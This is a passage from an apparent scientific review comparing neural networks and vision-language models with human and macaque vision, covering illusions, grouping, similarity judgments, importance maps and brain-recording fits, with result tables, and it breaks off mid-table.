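In their reply, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) agreed that networks will play an important part in modelling human vision and denied wanting to abandon them. They still disputed the claims that networks are the best current models and that a serious model of vision must be able to process real images. Many psychological theories explain experimental results well but cannot recognise a photograph.

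None of these replies removes the problem of features that occur together. Malhotra and Bowers later found that Brain-Score's predictions for two visual areas depended largely on image backgrounds, not on the objects. The claim that networks explain almost nothing is more doubtful, because networks show some of the effects.

### Effects that networks show and effects they lack

Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, tested many effects by turning each one into a comparison of distances between representations. In the Thatcher effect, for example, someone turns the eyes and mouth of a face upside down. The change is obvious when the face is upright but easy to miss when the whole face is inverted. A network shows the same effect if:

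distance(normal upright, altered upright) > distance(normal inverted, altered inverted)

If the distance were 8 for upright faces and 3 for inverted ones, the change would affect the network's representation much more in an upright face, as it does for people. If both distances were 8, the network would lack the effect. This method works even if the network never learned to answer questions about faces.

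| When the effect appeared | Effects |
|---|---|
| In networks with random weights | Global advantage, sparseness, relative size |
| After training on object recognition | Thatcher effect, mirror confusion, Weber's law, relative size, multiple object normalisation, correlated sparseness |
| Absent even after training | Processing of three-dimensional shape, surface invariance, occlusion, natural parts |

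Some of these effects are perceptual. Global advantage means people grasp an overall shape before its details, and mirror confusion means they mix up left–right mirror images more than up–down ones. Under Weber's law, the smallest noticeable difference is a fixed proportion of the original stimulus, so telling 1 centimetre from 2 is as easy as telling 2 from 4. Other effects, such as sparseness, concern how neurons respond.

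Some effects appeared in networks with random weights, so training cannot explain them, and comparisons with people need an untrained network as a control. Most of the effects missing from networks involve objects as solid things with surfaces and parts that can hide one another. Networks show more human effects than the summary by Bowers and colleagues suggests, although they may show them for different reasons than people do.

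To make such tests easier to run, Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *MindSet*, provide image sets for 30 psychological findings, along with code for generating more. They first released the toolbox in 2024, and Bowers is one of the authors. The sets fall into three groups:

- Low-level and mid-level vision, including Weber's law, grouping of dots, and the completion of partly hidden shapes.
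- Illusions of size, orientation and lightness, as well as the Thatcher effect in faces and in words.
- Recognition of shapes and objects, including dotted line drawings, shapes hidden among lines, new viewpoints and same-different judgments.

Researchers can compare distances, as Jacob and colleagues did, or check how well a network labels unfamiliar images. For illusions, they can also train a probe, called a decoder, to estimate one property, such as size. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks smaller when large circles surround it. A researcher trains a decoder to estimate the circle's size from images with the same elements scattered at random, which produce no illusion, then tests it on the real arrangement. If the circle is 50 pixels wide and the estimates are 46 with large neighbours and 54 with small ones, the errors are in the same direction as people's. The decoder might also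 err just because the arrangement is new to it, so an error in the predicted direction is better evidence than an error alone.

Researchers have found illusion-like responses in several types of network. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) cites work on brightness illusions in convolutional networks and diffusion models, and on illusory filling-in of surfaces in networks that reconstruct images from edges. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) measured the difference in network activity between two regions of an image. The difference was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large with the illusion's context as in matched images without it. Shuffling the pixels in one region removed the effect from the network's middle layers but not from one earlier layer, where local texture and contrast were apparently enough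 to produce it.

### A simpler model of colour similarity

Colour perception can be tested without object recognition. In *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023) asked people in an online survey to judge how similar images were in colour. Some images contained a single random colour or stripes of two colours. Others were blurry averages of the top 100 Google Image results for a common word, and the rest were small photographs from CIFAR-10.

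The researchers compared these judgments with the representations of three deep networks: a convolutional network and a vision transformer, both trained to classify images, and a convolutional network trained to transfer artistic styles. They also built a model without a deep network. It uses wavelets, small wave-shaped filters that measure how colour and brightness vary at different scales, and describes each image with 48 numbers.

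The wavelet model predicted human judgments better than any of the networks. It used a colour space designed so that equal distances look equally different to people, which might explain part of its advantage, but it still did better with the ordinary red, green and blue values on which the networks had trained. Among the networks, the style-transfer network did best, perhaps because colour matters more in its task.

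No layer of the convolutional classifier predicted people's judgments well. The deeper layers did better than the early ones, although Nadler and colleagues had reason to expect the early layers to retain more colour information.

People had to judge colour alone, whereas the distances between the networks' representations reflected everything encoded in them. This makes the comparison uneven for photographs, since a classifier should place a red car near a blue one. The problem is smaller for the images with one plain colour, where little else could vary. The result shows that the usual representations of these classifiers do not organise colour as people do, but it does not show that the networks lack the information. The wavelet model explains colour similarity but cannot recognise objects, so it leaves most of vision unexplained.

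### Grouping in 45 models

Gestalt psychologists studied how people organise what they see into wholes. Two of their principles are that people tend to see similar things as belonging together (similarity) and to complete incomplete shapes (closure). *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested these principles in 45 models using data from earlier studies of people. Fifteen were image encoders, which turn an image into numbers and do not produce words. The other 30 were vision-language models, seven with open weights and 23 closed commercial models.

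Models had four tasks: to name an object from its black silhouette, choose the odd one out among three coloured marks, count the colours in a scatterplot, and choose the odd one out among three photographs from THINGS. The table gives the highest and lowest scores from August 2026.

| Task | Test items | What counted as a match | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 80 | The most common answer of ten people | GPT-5.4-Pro, 86.5% | BEiT, 33.8% |
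| Odd colour out | 120 | The choice implied by 20 people's judgments | GPT-5.4-Pro, 76.7% | Claude Opus 4.5 and SmolVLM-2B, 30.8% |
| Counting colours | 40 | The true number | BEiT, 92.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0% |
| Odd object out | 500 | The most common human choice | GPT-5.5, 56.2% | ViT-B/16, 29.6% |

Model rankings varied greatly between tasks. BEiT, an image encoder, came last on silhouettes and first on counting colours. Rank correlations between tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62, so performance on one kind of grouping poorly predicted performance on the others.

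The counting task provides the least evidence about similarity to people, because it has no human answers for individual images. Athreya and Malladi instead compared each model's accuracy with a published range of six to twelve colours, beyond which people can no longer separate groups reliably. No family of models showed the human drop in accuracy around that range.

On the objects, even GPT-5.5 reached only about two thirds of the 86.3% ceiling, which is how often the majority's choice stayed the same when people repeated the test. That ceiling is higher than the 67.8% noise ceiling for THINGS because a group's majority choice is more stable than one person's answer.

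The silhouette task is the only one with separate measures of accuracy and error consistency. The ten people, whose answers came from the 2018 texture experiments, were right 71.9% of the time. Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate, but only four matched the average error consistency between two people.

| Observer | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People, average | 71.9% | 0.489 |
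| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |

The other 30 models that beat human accuracy had a median error consistency of 78% of the human figure. Newer models did not always make more human-like errors. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were slightly more accurate than Opus 4.6 but agreed with people much less.

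Eighty images are too few to support fine distinctions. Only about a dozen models have a 95% confidence interval for accuracy entirely above the human average. People also differ considerably from one another. When Athreya and Malladi compared each person with the other nine, the scores ranged from 0.313 to 0.616, with an average of 0.487. Most of the models fall within this range, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5. There is therefore better evidence that four models err like a typical person than that the rest err unlike any person.

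ImageNet-trained networks did badly on these silhouettes in 2018, so the high accuracy of the image encoders in the new test also needs explaining. Athreya and Malladi used the other 80 silhouettes to calculate an average representation for each category, then assigned each test image to the category with the nearest average. ResNet-50 reached 73.8% this way. Its representation apparently separates silhouettes fairly well, although its original classification layer, trained on photographs, does not use that information. The human participants had no practice with labelled silhouettes and saw each image only briefly.

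### Reading charts and comparing rocks

To read a chart, people must combine shapes, positions, numbers and words. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 851 questions from six tests of chart reading and compared their answers with people's. The best model overall was GPT-4V, which is now several generations old.

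Counting only answers in a valid format, GPT-4V scored 56 percentage points below people on one test of graph reading. It scored 12 and 6 points below people on two other tests, but those differences were not statistically reliable. The models also got different questions wrong than people did, and none predicted which questions people would find hard nearly as well as the noise in the human data would allow.

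Answer format had a large effect on these results. The share of valid answers ranged from 32% for one model to 83% for another. When Verma and colleagues counted invalid answers as wrong, GPT-4V's deficit on one test grew from 6 points to 26. Some of that gap arose because the model did not give a single number when asked for one, which has little to do with reading the chart. The study is good evidence about models of GPT-4V's generation, but it cannot show how models of late 2026 would perform.

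Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) found much closer agreement in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*. They asked models to rate the similarity of every pair among 360 photographs of rocks on a scale from 1 to 9. From the 64,620 ratings, they calculated a position for each rock in an eight-dimensional space, so that rocks rated as similar lay close together. They then rotated and stretched this space to match one based on human ratings and checked whether individual dimensions agreed.

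| Dimension | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Grain size | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Shininess | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Red or green hue | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.01 |

The numbers are correlations with the human dimensions. GPT-4o's weak correlation for hue rose to 0.80 when the researchers allowed ten dimensions, so the model had used hue in its ratings, but eight dimensions were too few to show it.

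Sanders and colleagues next tested whether these spaces could predict how people sort rocks into categories. They used an established psychological model in which people compare a new rock with the examples they remember:

similarity = exp(−c × distance)

probability of category A = total similarity to examples of A / total similarity to all examples

Suppose c = 1 and a new rock is at a distance of 1 from the only remembered example of category A and 2 from the only remembered example of category B. The similarities are 0.37 and 0.14, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The full model also allows for guessing and for more or less decisive choices.

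With GPT-4o's space, this model explained 89.5% of the variance in people's choices across 120 rocks and ten categories, compared with 83.5% for the space based on human ratings and 55.0% for ResNet-50's. The human space was very noisy because most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so GPT-4o's higher figure doesn't show that it represents rocks in a more human way than people do. After the researchers added five further dimensions and let the importance of each one vary, the GPT-4o and human spaces were almost equal, at 92.8% and 92.1%.

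The comparison with ResNet-50 is also uneven, because GPT-4o received images of two rocks together with an instruction to judge their visual similarity, while ResNet-50 processed each image separately. Still, GPT-4o's ratings reproduced most of the structure in people's judgments, even though the researchers had not trained it on those judgments.

### Seeing an illusion or recalling it

When a vision-language model reports that one line in the Müller-Lyer figure looks longer, it may be describing what it detects in the image, or it may recognise a famous figure and repeat what people say about it. To tell these apart, Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew 300 new images of 25 illusions in three versions. The first showed the usual illusion. The second reversed the elements that cause it, which in 13 of the illusions should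 make the other line, disc or patch look longer, larger or lighter. The third removed those elements but kept much of the figure's general appearance.

Watanabe tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026, with and without extended thinking, and collected 460,800 answers. For illusions with two possible sides, the main measure was:

D = answers naming the illusion's side / all answers naming a side

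A model that always answered "top" would score D = 0.5, because reversing the elements moves the illusion to the other side. Sonnet with thinking scored 0.81 when asked which side looked longer, larger or lighter. When Watanabe told it that the two were equal and asked which looked longer anyway, it scored 0.85 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.96). People likewise still see an illusion after learning that the two are equal. Haiku without thinking scored 0.55, close to chance.

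Sonnet's answers matched the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus illusions every time it named a side, but showed no consistent direction for the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer. Overall, 16 of the 25 illusions influenced its answers in the expected direction even after it had the correct information.

Models seem to have answered questions about some famous figures just by recognizing them. In the Kanizsa figure, discs with missing wedges create the impression of a triangle. When Watanabe turned the wedges outward, which removes the impression, the models still reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of cases. They also reported movement in versions of two motion illusions that should look still to people.

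Results from the reversed images show that many answers depended on the picture, but a model could still give the illusory answer without misjudging the lines' lengths. It could detect which way the fins point and use the learned fact that people see the line with outward-pointing fins as longer. Watanabe acknowledges that the data cannot rule this out. When asked which line was actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time.

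That accuracy does not prove that Sonnet measured the lines correctly, because they were always equal when the arrowheads were present. It could have recognised the figure and answered "same" from memory. Watanabe included real differences of 10% only in images without the elements that cause the illusion, and Sonnet detected those differences almost perfectly.

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* tests older models on changed illusions, in which the two targets really differ but the illusion's other elements stay in place. A model succeeded on an image only if it correctly answered both whether the targets were the same and whether they were different. GPT-5 succeeded on 91.7% of the original illusions and 4.5% of the changed ones. When the elements that cause the illusion were removed from the changed images, its success rate rose to 52.2%, so it could often detect the difference when the picture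 did not resemble a famous illusion.

On size illusions, instructing GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge raised its accuracy on changed images by 64 percentage points but lowered it on the originals by 84. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not depend on memory in the same way, scoring 45.5% on the originals and 50.7% on the changed images. These results are from January 2026 and do not show how Claude Sonnet 5.5 would respond to real differences inside an illusion.

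### What an answer in words can hide

A vision-language model usually contains a vision encoder, which converts the image into lists of numbers, and a language model, which uses those numbers and the question to produce words. The model can therefore answer wrongly even when the encoder has captured the relevant information. It may also give a human-like answer because its training text included descriptions of human perception.

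In the Gestalt results, LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, likely lost some of the information from its image encoder, a version of CLIP. On silhouettes, its error consistency with people was 0.452, almost the same as the 0.453 for CLIP tested alone. On the object odd-one-out task, CLIP matched people's choices 49.8% of the time and LLaVA-1.5 only 32.2%, less than the 39% it would have reached by always choosing the same position. LLaVA-1.5 seems to have kept the encoder's pattern of errors on silhouettes but made little use of its similarity information on the odd-one-out task. Part of the difference may come from the test, because LLaVA-1.5 had to compare three numbered objects in a single picture, whereas CLIP received each object as a separate image.

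Losing information between a model's encoder and its answers can also produce what looks like a human illusion. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's encoder contained a line's true direction, but the model's answers repeated a human error.

Counting errors depend heavily on how the question is worded. *DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used images containing something that suggested a wrong number, such as a mirror that doubled the objects or a pack of six bottles with "24" printed on it. The researchers asked each question once plainly and once with a cue, such as an instruction to ignore printed numbers. The scores date from October 2026.

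| Model | Plain question | With cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.1% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.3% | 44.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.1% | 38.0% |

The cue did not change the image, so on many of these questions the models could count correctly but had not counted in the intended way. General encouragement or a cue meant for a different problem produced at most a fifth of the improvement. Replacing "are there" with "are visible" changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy by nearly 7 points. Cues helped much less when the model had to estimate a large number of objects or count parts of a repeated structure, which suggests that those errors come more from failures to perceive or track the objects.

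Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that three earlier models had all answered wrongly, so the low scores do not mean that these models usually miscount. They did not measure how often the same decoys would mislead people. Someone asked how many bottles there are might also be unsure whether to count the ones in the mirror.

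## Image regions relied on, and brain recordings

An answer, right or wrong, does not show how a person or network reached it. Researchers therefore map which parts of an image people and networks rely on, and compare the networks' internal responses with brain recordings.

### Making importance maps

Linsley and colleagues used an online game, ClickMe, to map the parts of a photograph that people find most informative for recognising an object. Players highlight these parts to teach a virtual student (a neural network) to recognise the object. Different players highlighted similar parts, and these parts helped people recognise the object more than parts that merely catch the eye. The maps cover a large share of ImageNet.

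In an older method called Bubbles, researchers hide all of a picture except a few small, randomly placed spots. They repeat this with many arrangements and record which spots were visible when people answered correctly, so the method does not rely on people's opinions about what matters.

For a network, backpropagation can calculate how much each pixel affects the answer:

importance of pixel p = |∂s / ∂x_p|

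Here s is the network's score for a class and x_p is the brightness of the pixel. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score for "dog" from 5.00 to 5.03, the pixel's importance is about 3. Maps made this way tend to be speckled, so researchers smooth them, for example by averaging the gradients from several noisy copies of the image. They then correlate the network's map with the human map of the same image.

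ClickMe maps record which parts of an image people think are informative, while gradient maps measure how much the network's score would change if each part were altered slightly. A network may depend on a dog's face and still have a small gradient there, if slightly altering the face would barely change the score.

### Accuracy and agreement with human maps

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel et al., 2022) compared 84 networks with three sets of human data. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet relied on image features less like those people used.

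Linsley and colleagues report a similar pattern in a 2025 paper, but only above a certain accuracy. Agreement was highest for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose maps explained about half of the variance in the human maps, and it dropped steeply among more accurate networks. Vision transformers, for example, often relied on backgrounds and watermarks. Adversarial training also changes a network's gradients, so some of the ResNet-50's lead may come from cleaner maps rather than from relying on more human-like features.

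Fel and colleagues removed the trade-off with a training method called harmonization, which adds the human maps to the training objective. In outline, the network minimises:

loss = classification loss + λ × difference between the network's map and the human map

The number λ sets how much weight the maps get. Training now penalizes a network that names a dog correctly because of a watermark, since people did not highlight the watermark. Networks trained this way agreed more closely with people without losing accuracy.

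Training on human maps should bring networks closer to those maps, so measures that were not part of the training provide stronger evidence. Linsley and colleagues report that harmonized networks also became more human-like in their sensitivity to adversarial changes and better at predicting responses in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (IT). The original mismatch is therefore not an inevitable result of using deep networks.

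### Testing a map by masking the image

If a map shows what an observer uses, the observer should still be able to recognise the object when only the most important pixels remain. Muzellec, Kashef Alghetaa and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, used this idea to compare people's strategies with those of networks, even though nobody can calculate a gradient for a person:

1. They showed people photographs for 100 milliseconds and asked which of two objects each contained. They then chose the network whose accuracy varied most similarly from image to image.
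2. They calculated the network's importance map for each photograph and hid all but the highest-ranked pixels.
3. They tested people on the masked photographs and checked whether the images that were hard in full were also hard when masked.

The researchers first tried the procedure on pairs of networks, where they could compare the maps directly, using 11 architectures and 12 ways of calculating a map. For most networks, similarity in behaviour on masked images gave the same ranking as comparing the maps. However, maps of the same network varied far more between methods of calculation than between separately trained copies of the network. A single map is therefore a poor guide to a network's strategy unless an independent test supports the method used to calculate it.

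Fifty-six people then classified 40 photographs covered by masks made with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and a smoothed gradient method. With only 5% of the pixels visible, people were right 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The masks preserved the pattern of difficulty across images about as well as Bubbles masks, which had required roughly 46,000 trials to make and test.

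When only the background was hidden, people were right 93% of the time, but their accuracy on these images had a correlation of just 0.38 with their accuracy on the originals, compared with 0.56 for one set of Bubbles masks. The background apparently affects which photographs people find hard, although people made few errors from which to measure a pattern.

These results show that people and the best-matching network can use much of the same information. People may not depend on those pixels when they can see the whole photograph, though, because other parts might also have been enough.

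The experiment also found that the more accurate a network was, the more closely it matched people on which images were hard, with a correlation of 0.90 across the 11 networks. This need not contradict the falling agreement in the ClickMe comparison, because a network can do worse on the same photographs as people do while relying on different parts of them.

### Fitting network features to neurons

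Brain recordings make it possible to compare representations without asking for an answer. In the usual method, which Yamins and colleagues used in 2014, researchers predict each neuron's response from a weighted sum of the network's features:

predicted response to image i = b + Σ_k w_k × f_k(i)

Here f_k(i) is the value of feature k for image i. Researchers fit b and the weights w_k separately for each neuron, using images that are not in the test set.

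Linsley and colleagues used two sets of neural data as well as the ClickMe maps. On Brain-Score, predictions of IT improved as networks approached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then worsened. The best networks at that turning point explained about half of the neural variance. The other recordings came from monkeys looking at different places in natural photographs, and showed how strongly neurons responded to each part of a scene. Predictions of these responses also improved with accuracy up to a point and then declined.

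Of the hundreds of networks tested from one public library, about 30% matched people's accuracy on a carefully relabelled version of ImageNet, and four exceeded it. All four belonged to the EVA family, yet EVA-02, released in 2023, predicted neural responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex no better than MobileNetV3, a compact network from 2019.

To look for causes, Linsley and colleagues split the networks at the turning point. Among the less accurate networks, those that predicted better tended to have higher ImageNet accuracy and more training data. Among the more accurate ones, none of the recorded design choices, including architecture, number of layers, number of parameters and variety of training data, explained the differences in prediction.

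Those choices could still be causes, because networks near the top of a benchmark may vary too little in the factor that matters, and several factors usually change together. All the networks also finished their training by learning ImageNet labels, so the comparison could not test whether that last step causes the decline. The comparison does show that choosing another successful design from the library is unlikely to solve the problem.

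Linsley and colleagues propose changing both the data networks are trained on and how they learn. Networks could learn from continuous, changing scenes in which objects appear from many angles, as they do for infants, instead of from huge collections of still pictures. Simulated environments could now supply such scenes on a large scale. Earlier, smaller attempts had produced mixed results, and the proposal leaves open which training objective would suit this material and whether features such as noise in neurons would have to be built in.

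### Predicting the network from the brain

The standard fit can give a high score to a network with many features that the brain lacks. If only 100 of a network's 1,000 features match what IT encodes, the fitting procedure can set the weights of the other 900 to zero and still predict every neuron's response perfectly, even though the network's own answers may depend on all 1,000.

To detect such extra features, Muzellec, Kar and colleagues turned the fit around in *Reverse Predictivity*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in March 2026. They used recordings from macaque IT to predict the activity of each unit in a network:

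predicted activity of unit k = c + Σ_j v_j × r_j(i)

In this formula, r_j(i) is the response of neuron j to the image, and c and the weights v_j are fitted for each unit. In the example, the neurons would predict 100 units well and the other 900 badly.

According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, against natural, indoor or outdoor backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and artistic variations.

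Networks predicted neural responses much better than neurons predicted the networks' units. Networks that explained about 50% of the variance in neural responses often contained units that the neurons could not predict. Predictions between two monkeys were about equally good in both directions, so the asymmetry does not arise in every comparison between two visual systems.

The monkey comparison is a useful but incomplete control. Electrodes sample only a small fraction of IT, so a unit could seem to have no match there because the matching neurons weren't recorded. Two monkeys have similar brains and provide similar samples, whereas a network layer may have far more units than there are recorded neurons. *Reverse Predictivity* found that the number of dimensions in a network's features, its training objective and its resistance to adversarial changes all affected the score.

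Network units that could be predicted from the recorded neurons were better at predicting human behaviour than the units unique to the network. This makes it less likely that the result is only a sampling problem, in which some units seem unique because the electrodes missed the matching neurons.

Mahner and colleagues found a related pattern among 162 networks. Those with more of the dimensions that recur across networks better predicted both macaque IT activity and human similarity judgments. This gives some support to the idea, discussed in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026), that networks trained on large and varied datasets converge on the same representations and that the brain may share them. The unpredictable units suggest that the overlap is only partial, which counts against a strict version of that idea.

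### What a good fit can rest on

A network may also predict brain activity well because the network and the brain both respond to something other than the object's shape. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) found that image backgrounds had this effect in Brain-Score, and other studies suggest that texture does too.

In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) recorded EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp, from 57 people as they watched a rapid series of images based on 200 photographs from THINGS. Each photograph appeared unaltered, with its background removed, and as a synthetic texture that kept tiny local patterns but destroyed the object. For each pair of images, the researchers compared the difference between the two EEG responses with the difference between the images' representations in five networks.

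When people viewed the original images, network features computed from the textures predicted their EEG almost as well as features computed from the originals. The match was closest when people viewed the textures instead. A network can therefore predict much of this brain activity without any information about what the object is.

EEG blends the activity of many neurons, so it may miss finer differences that depend on an object's shape. The textures were also made with VGG-19, which is closely related to one of the tested networks, and they preserved mainly very small patterns. The shared information might be as simple as colour and fine contrast.

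*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (August 2026) extends the argument to neural responses across the visual hierarchy. Networks that recognize objects better do not reliably predict brain responses better, and the paper attributes the match between networks and the human visual system to texture-like representations that both share. This would make the decline that Linsley and colleagues found less puzzling, because a network could improve at naming objects without improving the part of its representation that predicts neural responses.

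Recordings from single brain areas make the idea plausible. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* varied the shape, texture and pose of objects independently while recording from macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex, and reports a bias towards texture there. *Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment* instead attributes the match between networks and EEG to the processing that divides a scene into parts. It reports that network layers better at categorising objects predicted EEG less well.

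If visual cortex does favour texture, it is unclear why people overwhelmingly chose shape in the cue-conflict experiments. The cortex may contain information about both, with later processing giving shape more weight when a person names an object. Two systems could then have similar representations in one area and still give different answers, which is one reason why a good fit to brain data does not establish human-like behaviour.

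A high Brain-Score may not even mean that a network represents texture the way people perceive it. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) measured how well the kind of filter correlations that style transfer uses to copy a texture captured human texture perception. They found no connection between this measure and the networks' Brain-Scores.

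Networks that fit brain recordings equally well can also differ from one another. Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes models that seemed to predict neural activity equally well. Researchers used the models to create images meant to set neurons' firing to precise levels, then showed the images to monkeys. The models differed in how well their images achieved this. Like controversial stimuli, these images distinguished models that ordinary images could not.

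Human-like behaviour also does not establish a brain-like representation. ChatGPT-3.5, a language model, reproduced much of the structure of human similarity judgments without needing anything resembling a visual cortex. Different features can also lead to the same choice, as they did for people and VGG-16 in the odd-one-out task. Behavioural and neural comparisons therefore test different claims, and a network can pass one and fail the other.

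### When the percept moves and the image does not

After someone watches a pattern drift to the right for a while, a stationary object seems to lie slightly to the left of its true position. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object...*, used this motion aftereffect to test whether IT cortex represents an object's true position or its perceived one.

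Twenty-two people watched drifting stripes, first for 30 seconds and then for 3 seconds at a time between trials. On each trial, they saw an object for 100 milliseconds and clicked where its centre had been. After rightward motion, they clicked on average 0.20 degrees of visual angle further left than in their earlier answers. After leftward motion, they clicked 0.13 degrees further right. The vertical positions of their clicks did not change.

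The researchers trained a decoder to estimate an object's position from monkeys' IT activity recorded before any drifting stripes appeared, then applied it to activity recorded after the stripes. Its estimates shifted left by 0.71 degrees after rightward motion. After leftward motion, they shifted right by 0.14 degrees, which was not statistically significant.

The same kind of decoder can read position from a network, often more accurately than from the recorded neurons. But a standard image network has no memory of earlier images, so it must respond to an image the same way before and after the stripes, and its failure can be predicted without an experiment. Yakubovskaya and colleagues therefore also tested networks that could, in principle, show the effect. They gradually weakened the responses of units in five image networks during the stripes, at rates measured in IT, and tested two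 networks built to process video. The table shows the difference between the positions estimated after leftward and rightward motion.

| Observer | Shift |
|---|---|
| People | 0.33° |
| Decoder reading macaque IT | 0.84° |
| SlowFast, a video network | 0.019° |
| ConvRNN, a video network with feedback | −0.002° |
| Five image networks with weakening responses | at most 0.002° |

Neither a record of recent images nor weaker responses to repeated stimulation was enough to produce the illusion. The researchers then measured how adaptation had changed the whole pattern of IT activity and imposed that change on three networks' features. The positions decoded from these features shifted as they had in the monkeys. This shows that the networks' features can represent the illusion, but it doesn't explain how the brain produces it, because the imposed change came from recordings that already contained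 the shift.

The comparison between species is also limited because the monkeys did not report where they saw the objects. The claim that IT follows the percept therefore assumes that they experience the illusion as people do. The neural shift was also clear for only one direction of motion. Still, the networks' failure differs in kind from most of the others, because the networks accurately located objects that people systematically mislocate.

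### What monkeys have in common with image-only networks

Monkeys have eyes and a visual cortex much like those of humans, but no language or human culture. If a network trained only on images differs from people in the same way monkeys do, the cause may be that it lacks knowledge people gain through language and culture, rather than that its vision is artificial.

*Visual Categorization* (Wang, 2026) discusses an experiment on this question and explains why it needed new images. Someone who sees a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other could infer that the rule is bird versus fish, or flying versus swimming. Only a new case, such as a penguin, shows which rule the person has learned.

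In the experiment, three macaques dragged pictures into one of two boxes and received juice for correct choices. Within days they learned to separate animals from objects, mammals from other animals, and natural things from manufactured ones, and they applied the rules to pictures they had never seen. The monkeys did much worse on two other rules, while people got nearly everything right. The monkeys were right 46% to 64% of the time on new pictures when separating things related to fire from things related to water, and were at chance (50%) when separating Western cultural objects from Eastern ones.

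Networks trained on images alone also struggled with these two rules, scoring 53% to 75% on fire and water and 46% to 60% on culture. CLIP, which was trained on images and captions, did better on both. Across all the tasks, the monkeys' pattern of successes and errors most resembled that of image-only networks, while the human pattern most resembled that of networks trained with text.

A purely visual system has little basis for linking a mooncake or an Easter egg to a culture, because nothing in the object's shape indicates its origin. Part of the gap between people and image-only networks therefore seems to come from knowledge that people acquire through language and culture. The experiment cannot separate the effects of language from those of culture, because monkeys lack both. It also cannot show that captions alone gave CLIP its advantage, because CLIP had learned from several hundred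 times as many images as the networks trained on ImageNet.

The monkeys had no words for anything in the pictures, yet they could still separate animals from objects when the pictures were cartoons without natural texture or silhouettes without inner detail. This makes a lack of language a much less likely explanation for the networks' trouble with shape. The monkeys' scores are not comparable with those from the earlier silhouette tests, because choosing between two boxes is easier than naming one of 16 categories.

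## Comparisons across many models: scale, data, objective and architecture

Public model libraries contain hundreds of trained networks, so researchers can give them all the same test and look for what the most human-like ones have in common. This takes much less computation than training new networks, but nobody designed these collections as experiments, and their members differ in several ways at once. Suppose three small networks trained on ImageNet all score 50% on some comparison with people, and three networks ten times as large, trained on a billion captioned images, all score 60%. Size correlates strongly with the score across the six networks, but it makes no difference within each group, and the whole gain could come from the images or the captions.

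Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing networks that differ in only one respect, or by checking whether a pattern also holds within each family of networks.

### Similarity judgments and more than 70 networks

*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared more than 70 networks with people. Most had learned to predict ImageNet labels, and their architectures ranged from AlexNet to vision transformers. Others had learned from images without labels, from images paired with text, or from larger labelled collections, including one with about three billion images.

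The human data came from three experiments. The largest contained 1.46 million odd-one-out choices about THINGS objects, with a noise ceiling of 67.2%. In each of the other two, 20 people arranged photographs on a screen so that similar ones lay close together. For these two experiments, the researchers ranked the image pairs by similarity, once for people and once for each network, then correlated the two rankings.

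Accuracy on ImageNet barely correlated with agreement with people's odd-one-out choices (a correlation of 0.10). The correlation was 0.70 on triplets whose correct answers came from category labels instead of people, so the task format does not explain the weak correlation. The table shows pairs of networks that are closely matched except in the factor named.

| What differs | Network | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with people |
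|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | ResNet-50, label smoothing | 77.6% | 45.8% |
| | ResNet-50, cosine softmax | 77.9% | 52.8% |
| Objective, no labels | ResNet-50, SwAV | 74.9% | 42.3% |
| | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 66.4% | 47.9% |
| Architecture | Inception-V1 | 73.6% | 50.4% |
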